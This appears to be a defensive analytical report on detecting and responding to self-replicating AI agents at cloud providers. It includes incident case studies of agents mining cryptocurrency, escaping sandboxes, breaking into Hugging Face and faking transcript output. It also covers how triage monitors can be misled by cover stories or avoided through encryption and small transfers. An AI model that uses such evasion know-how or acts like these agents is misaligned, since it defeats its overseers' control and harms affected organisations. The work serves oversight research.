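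Losses were low partly because most attacks set off several alarms, so wrongly closing one seldom hid the whole attack. The same could be true of a replication that triggers separate alarms for the transfer, the rental and the GPU load. But the complete system found only 17% of the attack types that Canale held back from tuning, and replication would probably be a new type for most monitors. The simulation also had unusually complete records. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the planted attackers only once within the daily limit on false alarms.

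Training a model for triage can make it miss more attacks. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm, 0 for passing one to a person, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for passing an attack on. If an alarm has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and passing it on scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36%. Canale suspects the reward caused this but couldn't confirm it. At the hypothetical provider, where *p* is 1 in 40,000, a model would score best by closing every alarm unless a missed case counted about 40,000 times as much as an unnecessary check.

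### Misleading the triage model

A system that copies itself can write some of the text that a triage model reads, such as file names, commands and job descriptions. Obvious attempts to mislead the model through this text rarely work. When Canale added instructions such as "classify as benign" to the logs, flash-lite closed one attack because of them and Gemini 4 closed none.

Plausible excuses worked much better. Canale had another model write a cover story, see the verdict and try again. One successful story described a debugging program as "authorized by the SRE [site reliability engineering] team for a production hotfix". Of the attacks that flash-lite hadn't already closed, it closed 56% within eight attempts, or 30% with the fixed policy. Against Gemini 4, the stories succeeded 17% of the time, or 8% with the policy. A real attacker might not see the verdicts, but could practise on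 the same model if it is publicly available.

The triage model may also share weaknesses with the system it watches. If both are versions of the same model, the copying system may be good at guessing which excuses the triage model will accept. Nobody seems to have measured this for replication, but the study by Tsegai and colleagues shows how much mistakes can overlap. All five common methods used GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same attacks. Running the same model five times therefore gives much less protection than five independent checks would.

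A provider can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer, though models trained on similar text may still be misled by similar explanations. It can also have people check a random sample of the alarms the model closes. Checking five a day at 20 minutes each takes less than two hours. These checks would show whether the model often closes alarms for bad reasons, but they would probably miss the one real case in a year.

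A better defence is to have the triage model rely on records that the copying system usually can't edit, such as traffic volumes and rental dates, and treat any explanation as a claim to check. When a job description cites an approval, software should look it up and pass the alarm to a person if the approval isn't on record.

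## What happened when real alarms fired on AI agents

In two well-documented incidents, infrastructure monitors raised alarms about unauthorised activity by AI agents. One agent mined cryptocurrency while a team linked to Alibaba was training it. In the other incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents took some of the steps that replication requires, such as connecting to outside machines and using computing power without permission, but neither incident involved copying model weights.

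A monitoring system can fail at detection (no alarm goes off in time), interpretation (staff misjudge what the alarm means), or escalation (the alarm, or what staff have learned from it, doesn't reach someone who can act).

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently, so detection and escalation both worked.

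The team first treated the alarms as a conventional security incident, wrongly suspecting badly configured traffic rules or an outside intruder. That was a reasonable guess, because criminals often hijack servers for mining, and an AI agent doing so unprompted was almost unheard of.

But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In the agent's logs, they saw that it had started the actions that produced the traffic, although its tasks had not called for them. It had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training and opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside machine can send commands back in.

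Matching timestamps can be weak evidence that an agent set off an alarm on a busy server. If agents run code on a server 30% of the time, eight unrelated alarms would all fall within those periods only about once in 15,000 times. At 95%, all eight would fall within them 66% of the time. The agent's own logs were therefore the stronger evidence, and a cloud provider would not normally have them.

The mining was probably easier for the firewall to detect than self-replication would have been, because mining produces recognisable traffic and an encrypted transfer of weights does not. A detector that relied on processor load might have missed the mining, because training keeps GPUs busy anyway. The researchers don't report how long the agent had been mining before the first alarm, or how long they took to find the cause, so the delay can't be estimated from this case.

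Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented the behaviour as an agent going rogue. The researchers describe it as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. An operator doesn't need to decide which description is right before responding, since the traffic looks the same either way.

### OpenAI's alarms before the intrusion

The second incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability and ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and, later, to get onto the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

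The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in 2026, makes it possible to follow the alarms on OpenAI's side.

| Date | What set off the alarm | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop | Interpretation |
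| 5 July | An outage of the package server | Staff shut the server down and fixed it; testing resumed on 7 July | Detection was late; interpretation and escalation were incomplete |
| 8 to 13 July | No alarm listed | None; agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face | Detection |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls from the package server's accounts | Staff began stopping the tests after five and a half hours | Detection was late; interpretation was slow |

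The June alarm came quickly, as agents had gained administrator access to the package server only the evening before. The responders traced the alarm to the right test and found that agents were using the server to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The test was still allowed to continue, which was a mistake.

OpenAI doesn't explain that decision. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to scan machines, so the alarm looked like a response to normal test activity. But the agents had permission to attack the targets in their tasks, not the server that supplied their software. A replication monitor would make the same mistake if it matched a transfer to an approved job without checking the destination. Alert fatigue may also have made staff more willing to accept an innocent explanation, though OpenAI doesn't say how many alarms they were handling.

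The agents then continued for another week. By 29 June, they could run their own programs on the server, and they used it so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The alarm on 5 July was partly luck, because agents that made fewer requests might not have caused an outage.

This time, the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. This was a fast and competent response to a vulnerable server, but it did much less about the agents, which were still looking for a way out. About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach the internet again.

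Escalation also failed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The responders on 27 June also saw the board. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

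### Two weeks without an alarm at OpenAI

OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm on its own systems between 5 and 19 July, although there was plenty to detect. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A single agent's rejected request may have looked unimportant, but a monitor that added up failures across the whole test might have detected the activity much earlier. Whether this would work depends on how often harmless agents try to reach forbidden addresses, and OpenAI has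 not published that figure.

A timely alarm would have left time to act. Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, more than three days before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July.

### Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the signals from its security tools, and correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. Combining weak signals worked in this case, at least for detection.

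Accounts of Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July differ on what went wrong next. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but the system did not rate the alarm as severe enough and nobody saw the whole picture in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* place the failure later, between the system connecting the signals and on-call staff noticing the alarm. This second account better fits Hugging Face's own disclosure and its remedy, which was to make sure that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The main failure was therefore probably in escalating the alarm to staff.

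The delay mattered because the agents moved quickly over a weekend. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze, they had full control of a machine by 19:53. They had administrator access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of the first command. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. If the signals were already strong enough on Saturday afternoon, a page followed by two hours of work could have stopped most of this.

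Defenders may have missed an even earlier opportunity. Kaspersky reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' requests over several days, but nobody followed up. Security systems often record blocked requests as routine information because the defence worked. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. A test that adds up failures, like those designed to detect scanning worms, could combine these thousands of minor events into growing evidence. Kaspersky recommends a simpler version that automatically raises an alarm's priority when the number of blocked requests jumps.

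SANS also recommends decoy credentials, which may work better than decoy weight files. The agents in this incident collected credentials wherever they found them and tried many, so they would probably have tried a fake one.

### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Most of the records came from the agents' own logs, which responders had recovered from an outside machine the agents were using, and the company matched them with its own records, according to its explanation quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The total therefore shows how much the agents did, not how much Hugging Face's monitors detected, and dividing the number of alarms by 17,600 would not give a detection rate.

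Checking 6,280 groups by hand at five minutes each would take about 520 hours. Hugging Face used language models and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A monitoring team that plans to use a language model for investigation should test it on real attack records before an incident.

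The investigation also confirmed that it is useful to keep records even if nobody can interpret them at first. The agents had encoded much of the data they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators could read the rest once they had worked out the encoding.

### The alarm that led to the response

OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems almost a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face, not the intrusion itself. If all the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned about the intrusion only from Hugging Face.

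The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took full control of a machine, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but they should not be stored where the monitored systems can reach them.

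Connecting the two incidents required records from both companies. Hugging Face had announced its intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. A few credentials and names were enough to link the incidents, which supports the idea of providers asking each other narrow questions.

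OpenAI also had trouble finding every running copy of the models involved. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version that was receiving little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI had set up this version itself, so the model had not copied itself. But a monitor that compares running models with an approved list depends on the accuracy of that list, and a leading AI company overlooked one of its own models for six days during an emergency.

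### OpenAI's new rules for alarms

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a task. Its monitors check this text together with the agent's actions, and now cover reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alarms page them at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alarm is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

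Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alarm on 19 July, and notification and checking had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, about four and a half hours earlier than it did and before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Whether the rule would have helped on 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The alarm correctly reported a port sweep, and staff correctly traced it to an approved test. If they had then called the alarm a false positive, the test would have continued as it did. The rule should therefore require staff to confirm that someone authorised the specific action, including its target, and not just the overall test.

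An hour may also be too long for a system that copies itself, since one as fast as Palisade's agents could finish a copy before the pause. A shorter limit would give staff less time to investigate and cause more unnecessary pauses.

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and a monitor that reads an agent's plans has better evidence of intent than one that sees only traffic. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false-positive rate. If OpenAI ran a million episodes a month and the monitors paged staff for 1 in 10,000 harmless ones, there would be about three false pages a day. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 33, and staff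 might start to treat them as routine. A page also helps only if the person who receives it makes the right decision, and the response in June failed at that step.

Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before its publication. They did find a problem for any monitor that reads transcripts. In more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false output, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. The examples were crude tests that a reader could easily notice. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully altered the underlying transcript afterwards, so the transcripts accurately recorded what the agents produced, including the false output.

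Infrastructure records can expose this kind of deception. If a transcript shows a harmless command while network records show a large upload, the mismatch is reason to raise an alarm. OpenAI is also adding more infrastructure monitoring, including sensors on individual machines, tripwires, and detectors for unusual volumes of outgoing data. It also runs automated tests to check that its controls still work. These measures are more relevant to cloud providers than reasoning monitors, because a provider normally can't read the reasoning of a model that a customer runs.

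### Cases without an alarm

Neither incident tested the detectors for large transfers of weights. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, less than 2% of a 54-gigabyte model. An egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day would not have blocked it. The agents also encrypted a 16-megabyte archive and split it into five parts before uploading it, which would defeat a search for known files but not a monitor of total volume.

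Both incidents are also public because someone eventually detected them. Cases in which no alarm went off, or in which staff closed the alarm and never returned to it, are missing from the record, so we can't conclude from these two that monitors usually catch such agents in the end.

Unauthorised access by AI agents can go unnoticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident became public. The search found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had reached the open internet during three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic identified these incidents months after the first one occurred.

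Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, one of the few measured base rates for unauthorised activity by AI agents. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would have raised about 14 false alarms and five real ones on these runs, a precision of about 28%. That is far better than the hypothetical cloud provider's 0.0025%, because the activity was far more common. But these were hacking tests in which someone had left internet access on by mistake, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary work. The true rate for such tests may also be higher, since the review could have missed some cases.

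The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI systems can do. It bases this partly on exercises in April and June 2025, in which participants talked through an imagined loss of control at an AI company. Such exercises are better evidence about how people make decisions than about how well detectors work. Verma (2026) makes a similar argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the same institute after the summer's incidents. AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents, but in Verma's view their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

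The OpenAI incident partly supports this argument. Detection failed between 8 and 13 July, when it mattered most. In June the detector worked, but people let the agents continue, a decision that better detectors would not have changed. The institute wrote in August that none of the incidents it examined had real-time monitoring. That claim is too broad for OpenAI, whose security tool had raised an alarm within a day of the agents taking over the package server.

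The institute has a stronger case when it asks who else was affected. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, which may have made the intrusion easier to find. An organisation with weaker monitoring could have had a similar intrusion and still not know.

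## Deciding what an alarm may stop

OpenAI's staff had to decide in the middle of an incident whether to stop a test. A provider can prepare for such decisions by working out in advance which responses an alarm justifies. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when

$$qL > (1-q)C$$

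At the hypothetical provider, about one alarm in 40,000 is real, so acting on every alarm pays only if a missed case costs more than about 40,000 times as much as each action. If a review costs $50, including the customer's time and the analyst's, reviewing every alarm pays if a missed case costs more than about $2 million. Stopping a flagged job might cost $5,000 in refunds and lost work, so stopping every flagged job pays only if a missed case costs more than about $200 million.

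A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Its alarms don't justify expensive responses by themselves, but cheap responses may still be worthwhile, and they can provide the evidence for an expensive one. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, and the provider stops only the jobs they pass on. About one in 2,200 of those jobs is a real case. The reviews and stoppages together cost about $11 million a year, so they are worth the money if a missed case costs more than about $13.5 million.

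Sometimes an operator should ignore the monitor. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated that, if a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, the operator of one detector should never respond to an alarm when fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion. When more than about one in 140 was, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm. The second case could arise after a confirmed replication. If one in a hundred of the machines that a copy contacted now holds another copy, pausing all of them at $5,000 each pays if each copy would cause more than about $500,000 of damage.

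The rule depends on an estimate of the loss, and people disagree about that by many orders of magnitude.

| Loss prevented by catching one case | Most the provider should spend per alarm | Total for a year's alarms |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2.50 | $91,000 |
| $2 million | $50 | $1.8 million |
| $200 million | $5,000 | $183 million |
| $10 billion | $250,000 | $9.1 billion |

A small open model on one rented GPU might do less than $100,000 of damage. Someone who fears that a copied frontier model could cause a catastrophe would choose the last row or go beyond it, and records of past cases can't settle the disagreement. The provider pays for the reviews, but most of the loss might fall on other people, so a provider that counted only its own losses would probably do too little.

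Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, warn that trying to quantify every cost usually gives misleading results, and they prefer relative scales. On their scale, an intruder who gains full control of a machine does 100 points of damage, and responding costs 40 to 60. A simple probe does 2 points of damage and costs 5 to respond to, so the operator should only log it. But their rule for responding compares damage with cost and ignores how likely the alarm is to be real. If the hypothetical provider followed it, it could end up making expensive responses to thousands of false alarms.

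The calculation also assumes that someone is free to review the next alarm. An overloaded team neglects one alarm when it reviews another, so it should rank alarms by the possible loss as well as by how likely they are to be real.

### What automatic action has cost

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that caused its software to mistake svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus and quarantine it on computers running one version of Windows XP. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that affected machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee issued a correction, and Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (2010) explained how to restore the file. A machine without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so somebody presumably had to repair it by hand.

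This was a single false positive, but it affected many machines because they all had the same file. A replication monitor could produce a similar error if a popular program started moving model files in a new way. The harm from automatic action therefore depends on how many customers one faulty rule can affect, as well as the average harm per alarm.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is often mentioned alongside McAfee's, but it was caused by a memory error, not a false positive. CrowdStrike's sensor runs on customers' computers and looks for suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a defective update to the patterns the sensor looks for, and a bug in its checking software let the update through. When the sensor loaded the update, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

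CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024), and the disruption stranded passengers at many airports. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The update was only meant to collect data about possible new attacks, so even a rule that just logs can do great damage if its software runs deep inside customers' machines. A monitor that reads traffic and billing records from outside avoids this risk. CrowdStrike also promised to release such updates to a small group of machines first, which would probably have exposed McAfee's mistake too.

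The closest precedent for a false alarm from a replication monitor is a May 2019 incident at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. A customer called Raisup started ten machines in quick succession and ran them at almost full load. A detector for cryptocurrency mining locked the account and powered the machines down. The detector was supposed to exempt customers in good standing, but payment history was one of the criteria, and Raisup had none because it was using credit. A detector might have trouble distinguishing a customer like Raisup from a copy of an AI system on a newly rented machine.

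Human review then made things worse. An employee unlocked the account after 12 hours but forgot to mark the heavy load as approved, so the detector locked it again about three hours later. After another 29 hours, a second employee refused to restore access, partly because an older account had used the same login key. DigitalOcean reversed the decision after the customer complained on Twitter. Altogether, the account was locked for about 46 hours.

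DigitalOcean considered requiring two employees to agree before it issued a final denial of an appeal, which would also help with replication alarms. But it also planned to stop automatically shutting down accounts more than 90 days old, which would help an AI system that took over an old account. It planned to exempt an account from automatic security measures for a time after an employee unlocked it, which would help a system that talked an employee into unlocking one.

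Undoing a suspension quickly may not limit the damage much. In May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google restored access within about ten minutes, but Railway's disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately. The outage lasted about eight hours and spread to applications on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's cloud. Those applications were still running, but nobody could reach them because Railway kept the system that directed traffic to them at Google.

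Google suspended Railway without warning, in an automated action that affected many accounts. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it, so a security detector may not have been responsible. In 2018, Google suspended another customer's application without warning, then apologised and promised to review its procedures, according to eWeek.

Rare failures like Railway's can account for most of the average cost of acting. If one wrongful stoppage in 1,000 caused $10 million of damage, the hypothetical provider's average cost per stoppage would rise by $10,000, from $5,000 to $15,000. Stopping every flagged job would then be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about $600 million in harm. A provider can reduce this risk by listing the customers on whom many others depend and requiring a person to approve any action against them.

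### Responses from mild to severe

Stopping a job is one of several responses to an alarm. These responses differ in how much they delay a copy and how much they harm an innocent customer.

| Response | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | Preserves evidence but stops nothing | Uses storage and intrudes on the customer's privacy |
| Ask the account holder | May expose a hijacked account, or warn the intruder | Takes a few minutes of the customer's time |
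| Slow the traffic | Delays the copy | Delays a legitimate transfer |
| Isolate the machine from the network | Stops transfers and outside commands, though the copy may keep running | Takes the customer's service offline |
| Take a snapshot and pause the machine | Stops the copy and preserves evidence | Interrupts work that can usually resume |
| Terminate the machine | Stops the copy but may destroy evidence | May destroy the customer's work |

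To choose between two responses, the provider should compare the extra loss the stronger one would prevent with its extra cost. Suppose a replication would cost $50 million. Slowing the traffic costs $50 per false alarm and prevents 40% of the loss, while pausing the machine costs $5,000 and prevents 90%. Slowing the traffic is worth the cost if at least one alarm in 400,000 is real. Pausing the machine prevents another $25 million of loss but costs another $4,950, so it is the better choice only if at least one alarm in about 5,000 is real. One in 40,000 first alarms is real, so this provider should slow the traffic at the first alarm and pause the machine if a reviewer passes the alarm on.

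Asking the account holder is an easy way to find out whether anyone gave permission. The provider should use contact details that the customer registered well before the suspicious activity, because an AI system in control of the account may also be able to read and answer its messages. The question also has to be clear. Fortune (2016) describes how Google warned the start-up CareSet about unexpected traffic and told it to fix the problem or explain it. CareSet's staff couldn't understand the email or open the link to the proposed remedy, and Google shut them down three days later. A question such as "Did you send 54 gigabytes to this new machine at 14:10?" would be more likely to get a useful answer.

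A snapshot is a saved image of a machine. Many cloud snapshots save only the disk, so a running copy's instructions and recent activity could be lost when the machine stops. A provider that relies on snapshots should check beforehand that it can save the machine's memory too. Once the provider has isolated and paused a machine, terminating it is rarely urgent, because a paused copy can't do anything.

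### Slowing traffic with a throttle

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed that computers automatically slow suspicious connections, because viruses spread much faster than people can respond. An infected machine tries to contact many different machines quickly, while an ordinary one mostly returns to the few it has contacted recently.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that does this. The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses a machine has contacted. Connections to those addresses go through immediately. When the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue, and the throttle releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections. A harmless program that contacts a few extra machines waits a second or two, but a fast worm soon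 fills the queue.

If a worm tries *r* new addresses a second, the queue grows by about *r* − 1 each second and fills after roughly

$$t \approx \frac{100}{r-1} \text{ seconds}$$

At 20 attempts a second, this gives 5.3 seconds, and Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4. The throttle stopped the real Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through.

The effect on normal users seemed small. Researchers who had the throttle on their own machines reported no problems, and early results from a larger trial showed no noticeable slowdown. When Twycross and Williamson replayed records of legitimate traffic through a simulated throttle, most of it passed without delay and the throttle flagged none of it as a worm. These were preliminary results from one company's network, and Twycross and Williamson don't report the share of connections that the throttle delayed.

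Throttles helped much less when only some machines had them. On a test network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines changed this time only slightly. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm couldn't spread at all.

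Wong, Bielski and Studer (2005) later compared several ways of limiting connections. They found that limits based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. Worms that try random numerical addresses don't need to look up names, but an AI agent that rents a machine or downloads a model from a public site probably looks them up, so this kind of limit might not slow it.

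Williamson's throttle wouldn't slow an agent that contacts only one new machine an hour either. A provider could limit data instead of connections, for example by letting an account send 10 gigabytes to new destinations at full speed, then slowing the rest to 10 megabits a second until someone approves the transfer. A 54-gigabyte model would then take about ten hours to send instead of seven minutes, and a 1-terabyte model would take more than nine days. A legitimate customer could get the limit lifted by answering one question. The limit would irritate customers who often move large files to new destinations, so the provider should let them register those destinations in advance.

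### Waiting for more evidence

A provider can also investigate further before doing anything severe. *A cost-based analysis of intrusion detection system configuration* describes the trade-off between blocking flagged traffic immediately, which may delay harmless users, and letting it through during the investigation, which exposes the system to attack.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long an operator should wait before acting on an alarm when real intruders are rare. The best policy is difficult to use in practice, so the paper also proposes a simpler one with a shorter planning horizon. In simulations, this policy did better than the policies operators often use, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

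In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender keeps updating the probability that an intrusion has begun, based on all the alerts and login attempts so far. The paper proves that, in its model, an optimal policy is to act once this probability passes a fixed threshold. The threshold may be higher than the break-even point of the simple cost rule, because waiting lets the defender learn more before acting. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the approach to a series of defensive actions, which suits a provider that might first slow a transfer and later pause the machine.

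Suppose the hypothetical provider waits an hour after each alarm and uses the new evidence to dismiss so many false alarms that one in 400 of the remaining alarms is real. Suppose also that it dismisses no real cases, but half the loss occurs during the hour. Pausing the remaining machines is then worthwhile if a missed case would cost more than about $4 million, compared with a threshold of $200 million for pausing every machine immediately. Waiting cuts the cost of false alarms from about $200 million to about $2 million per real case but fails to prevent half the loss, so it is better than pausing immediately only if a missed case would cost less than about $400 million.

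A developer should probably stop any unapproved transfer of a closed frontier model's weights out of its network immediately, because the loss could be very large and most of the harm may be done once the copy is complete. False alarms are also less of a problem for the developer, because it knows which transfers it has approved and would interrupt only its own work.

### Response time and the speed of copying

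Human attackers already move faster than many security teams respond. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Customers who appeal a suspension may wait far longer, since Google promises an answer within two business days.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending a 54-gigabyte model at 1 gigabit a second | 7 minutes |
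| Average criminal intruder's move to another machine | 29 minutes |
| One copy by Palisade's agents | 30 to 60 minutes |
| OpenAI's limit for showing that a severe alarm is false | 30 minutes |
| DigitalOcean's two reviews | 12 hours and 29 hours |
| Google's answer to an appeal | Up to two business days |

If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 4,096 in the 12 hours that DigitalOcean's first review took. Failed attempts and a shortage of suitable machines would slow this growth a lot, but a person who starts work the next morning would still face a much larger problem. DigitalOcean had shut the machines down before the review, so the delay harmed an innocent customer, but leaving them running until the review was done would have helped a real intruder.

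The first response to a suspected copy therefore has to be automatic. Because the suspicion will usually be wrong, the response should also be mild and easy to reverse. Slowing the transfer is both, and it gives staff hours instead of minutes to investigate. If the backlog is short, a 20-minute review would finish long before the slowed 54-gigabyte transfer.

A provider that also lets software pause machines should limit how many accounts it can pause without approval, perhaps to five an hour. A faulty rule could then stop five customers, instead of thousands, before anyone noticed. A real outbreak would reach the limit too, so the software should then page someone who can raise it. Meanwhile, it could keep slowing transfers from other suspicious accounts.

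### Who may act on a customer's machine

A cloud provider's authority to act comes mainly from its contract with the customer. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers who receive an abuse notice to fix the violations promptly and review its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Such policies typically forbid hacking and fraud, which would cover a hijacked account or one opened with a stolen card. It's less clear whether these policies cover an AI system that paid for its machine and attacked nobody. Providers could remove the doubt by adding a clause that lets them slow or briefly pause a machine while they check whether a person authorised the software on it.

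Other organisations have much less authority. An AI developer that traces a stolen model to a rented server can ask the provider to act, or go to the police or a court, but it generally may not break into the server and delete the files. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, with no general exception for recovering stolen property. Governments can sometimes go further. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to remove malicious programs from hundreds of hacked email servers without asking the owners.

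A court order takes time to get and may not apply to a machine in another country. Palisade's chain of copies crossed four countries in less than three hours. Providers could agree in advance whom to contact at each company and what evidence would justify slowing or pausing a machine on another provider's request. The provider receiving the request would still have to decide for itself, because it has the contract with the customer. For a TV box at home, the internet provider may be able to block the traffic, but usually only the owner can switch the box off.

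## Testing a monitor with almost no real cases

Choosing a response requires measuring the monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate. Most providers have no confirmed case of replication, so they can estimate the detection rate only by staging copies themselves. Harmless jobs are plentiful, but demonstrating a very low false-positive rate takes an enormous number of them.

### How many trials an error rate needs

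If a monitor's true error rate is *r*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that chance is below 5% and the test still produces no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than *r*. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Suppose testers plant 60 copies and the monitor detects all of them. Its miss rate is then below about 5%. If three million harmless jobs pass without an alarm, its false-positive rate is below 1 in a million. A single error during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

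| Claim | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time at a million jobs a day, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate under 10% | 30 | 47 | Depends on planted copies |
| Miss rate under 5% | 60 | 95 | Depends on planted copies |
| False-positive rate under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 43 minutes |
| False-positive rate under 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3 days |
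| False-positive rate under 2.5 in a billion | 1.2 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.3 years |

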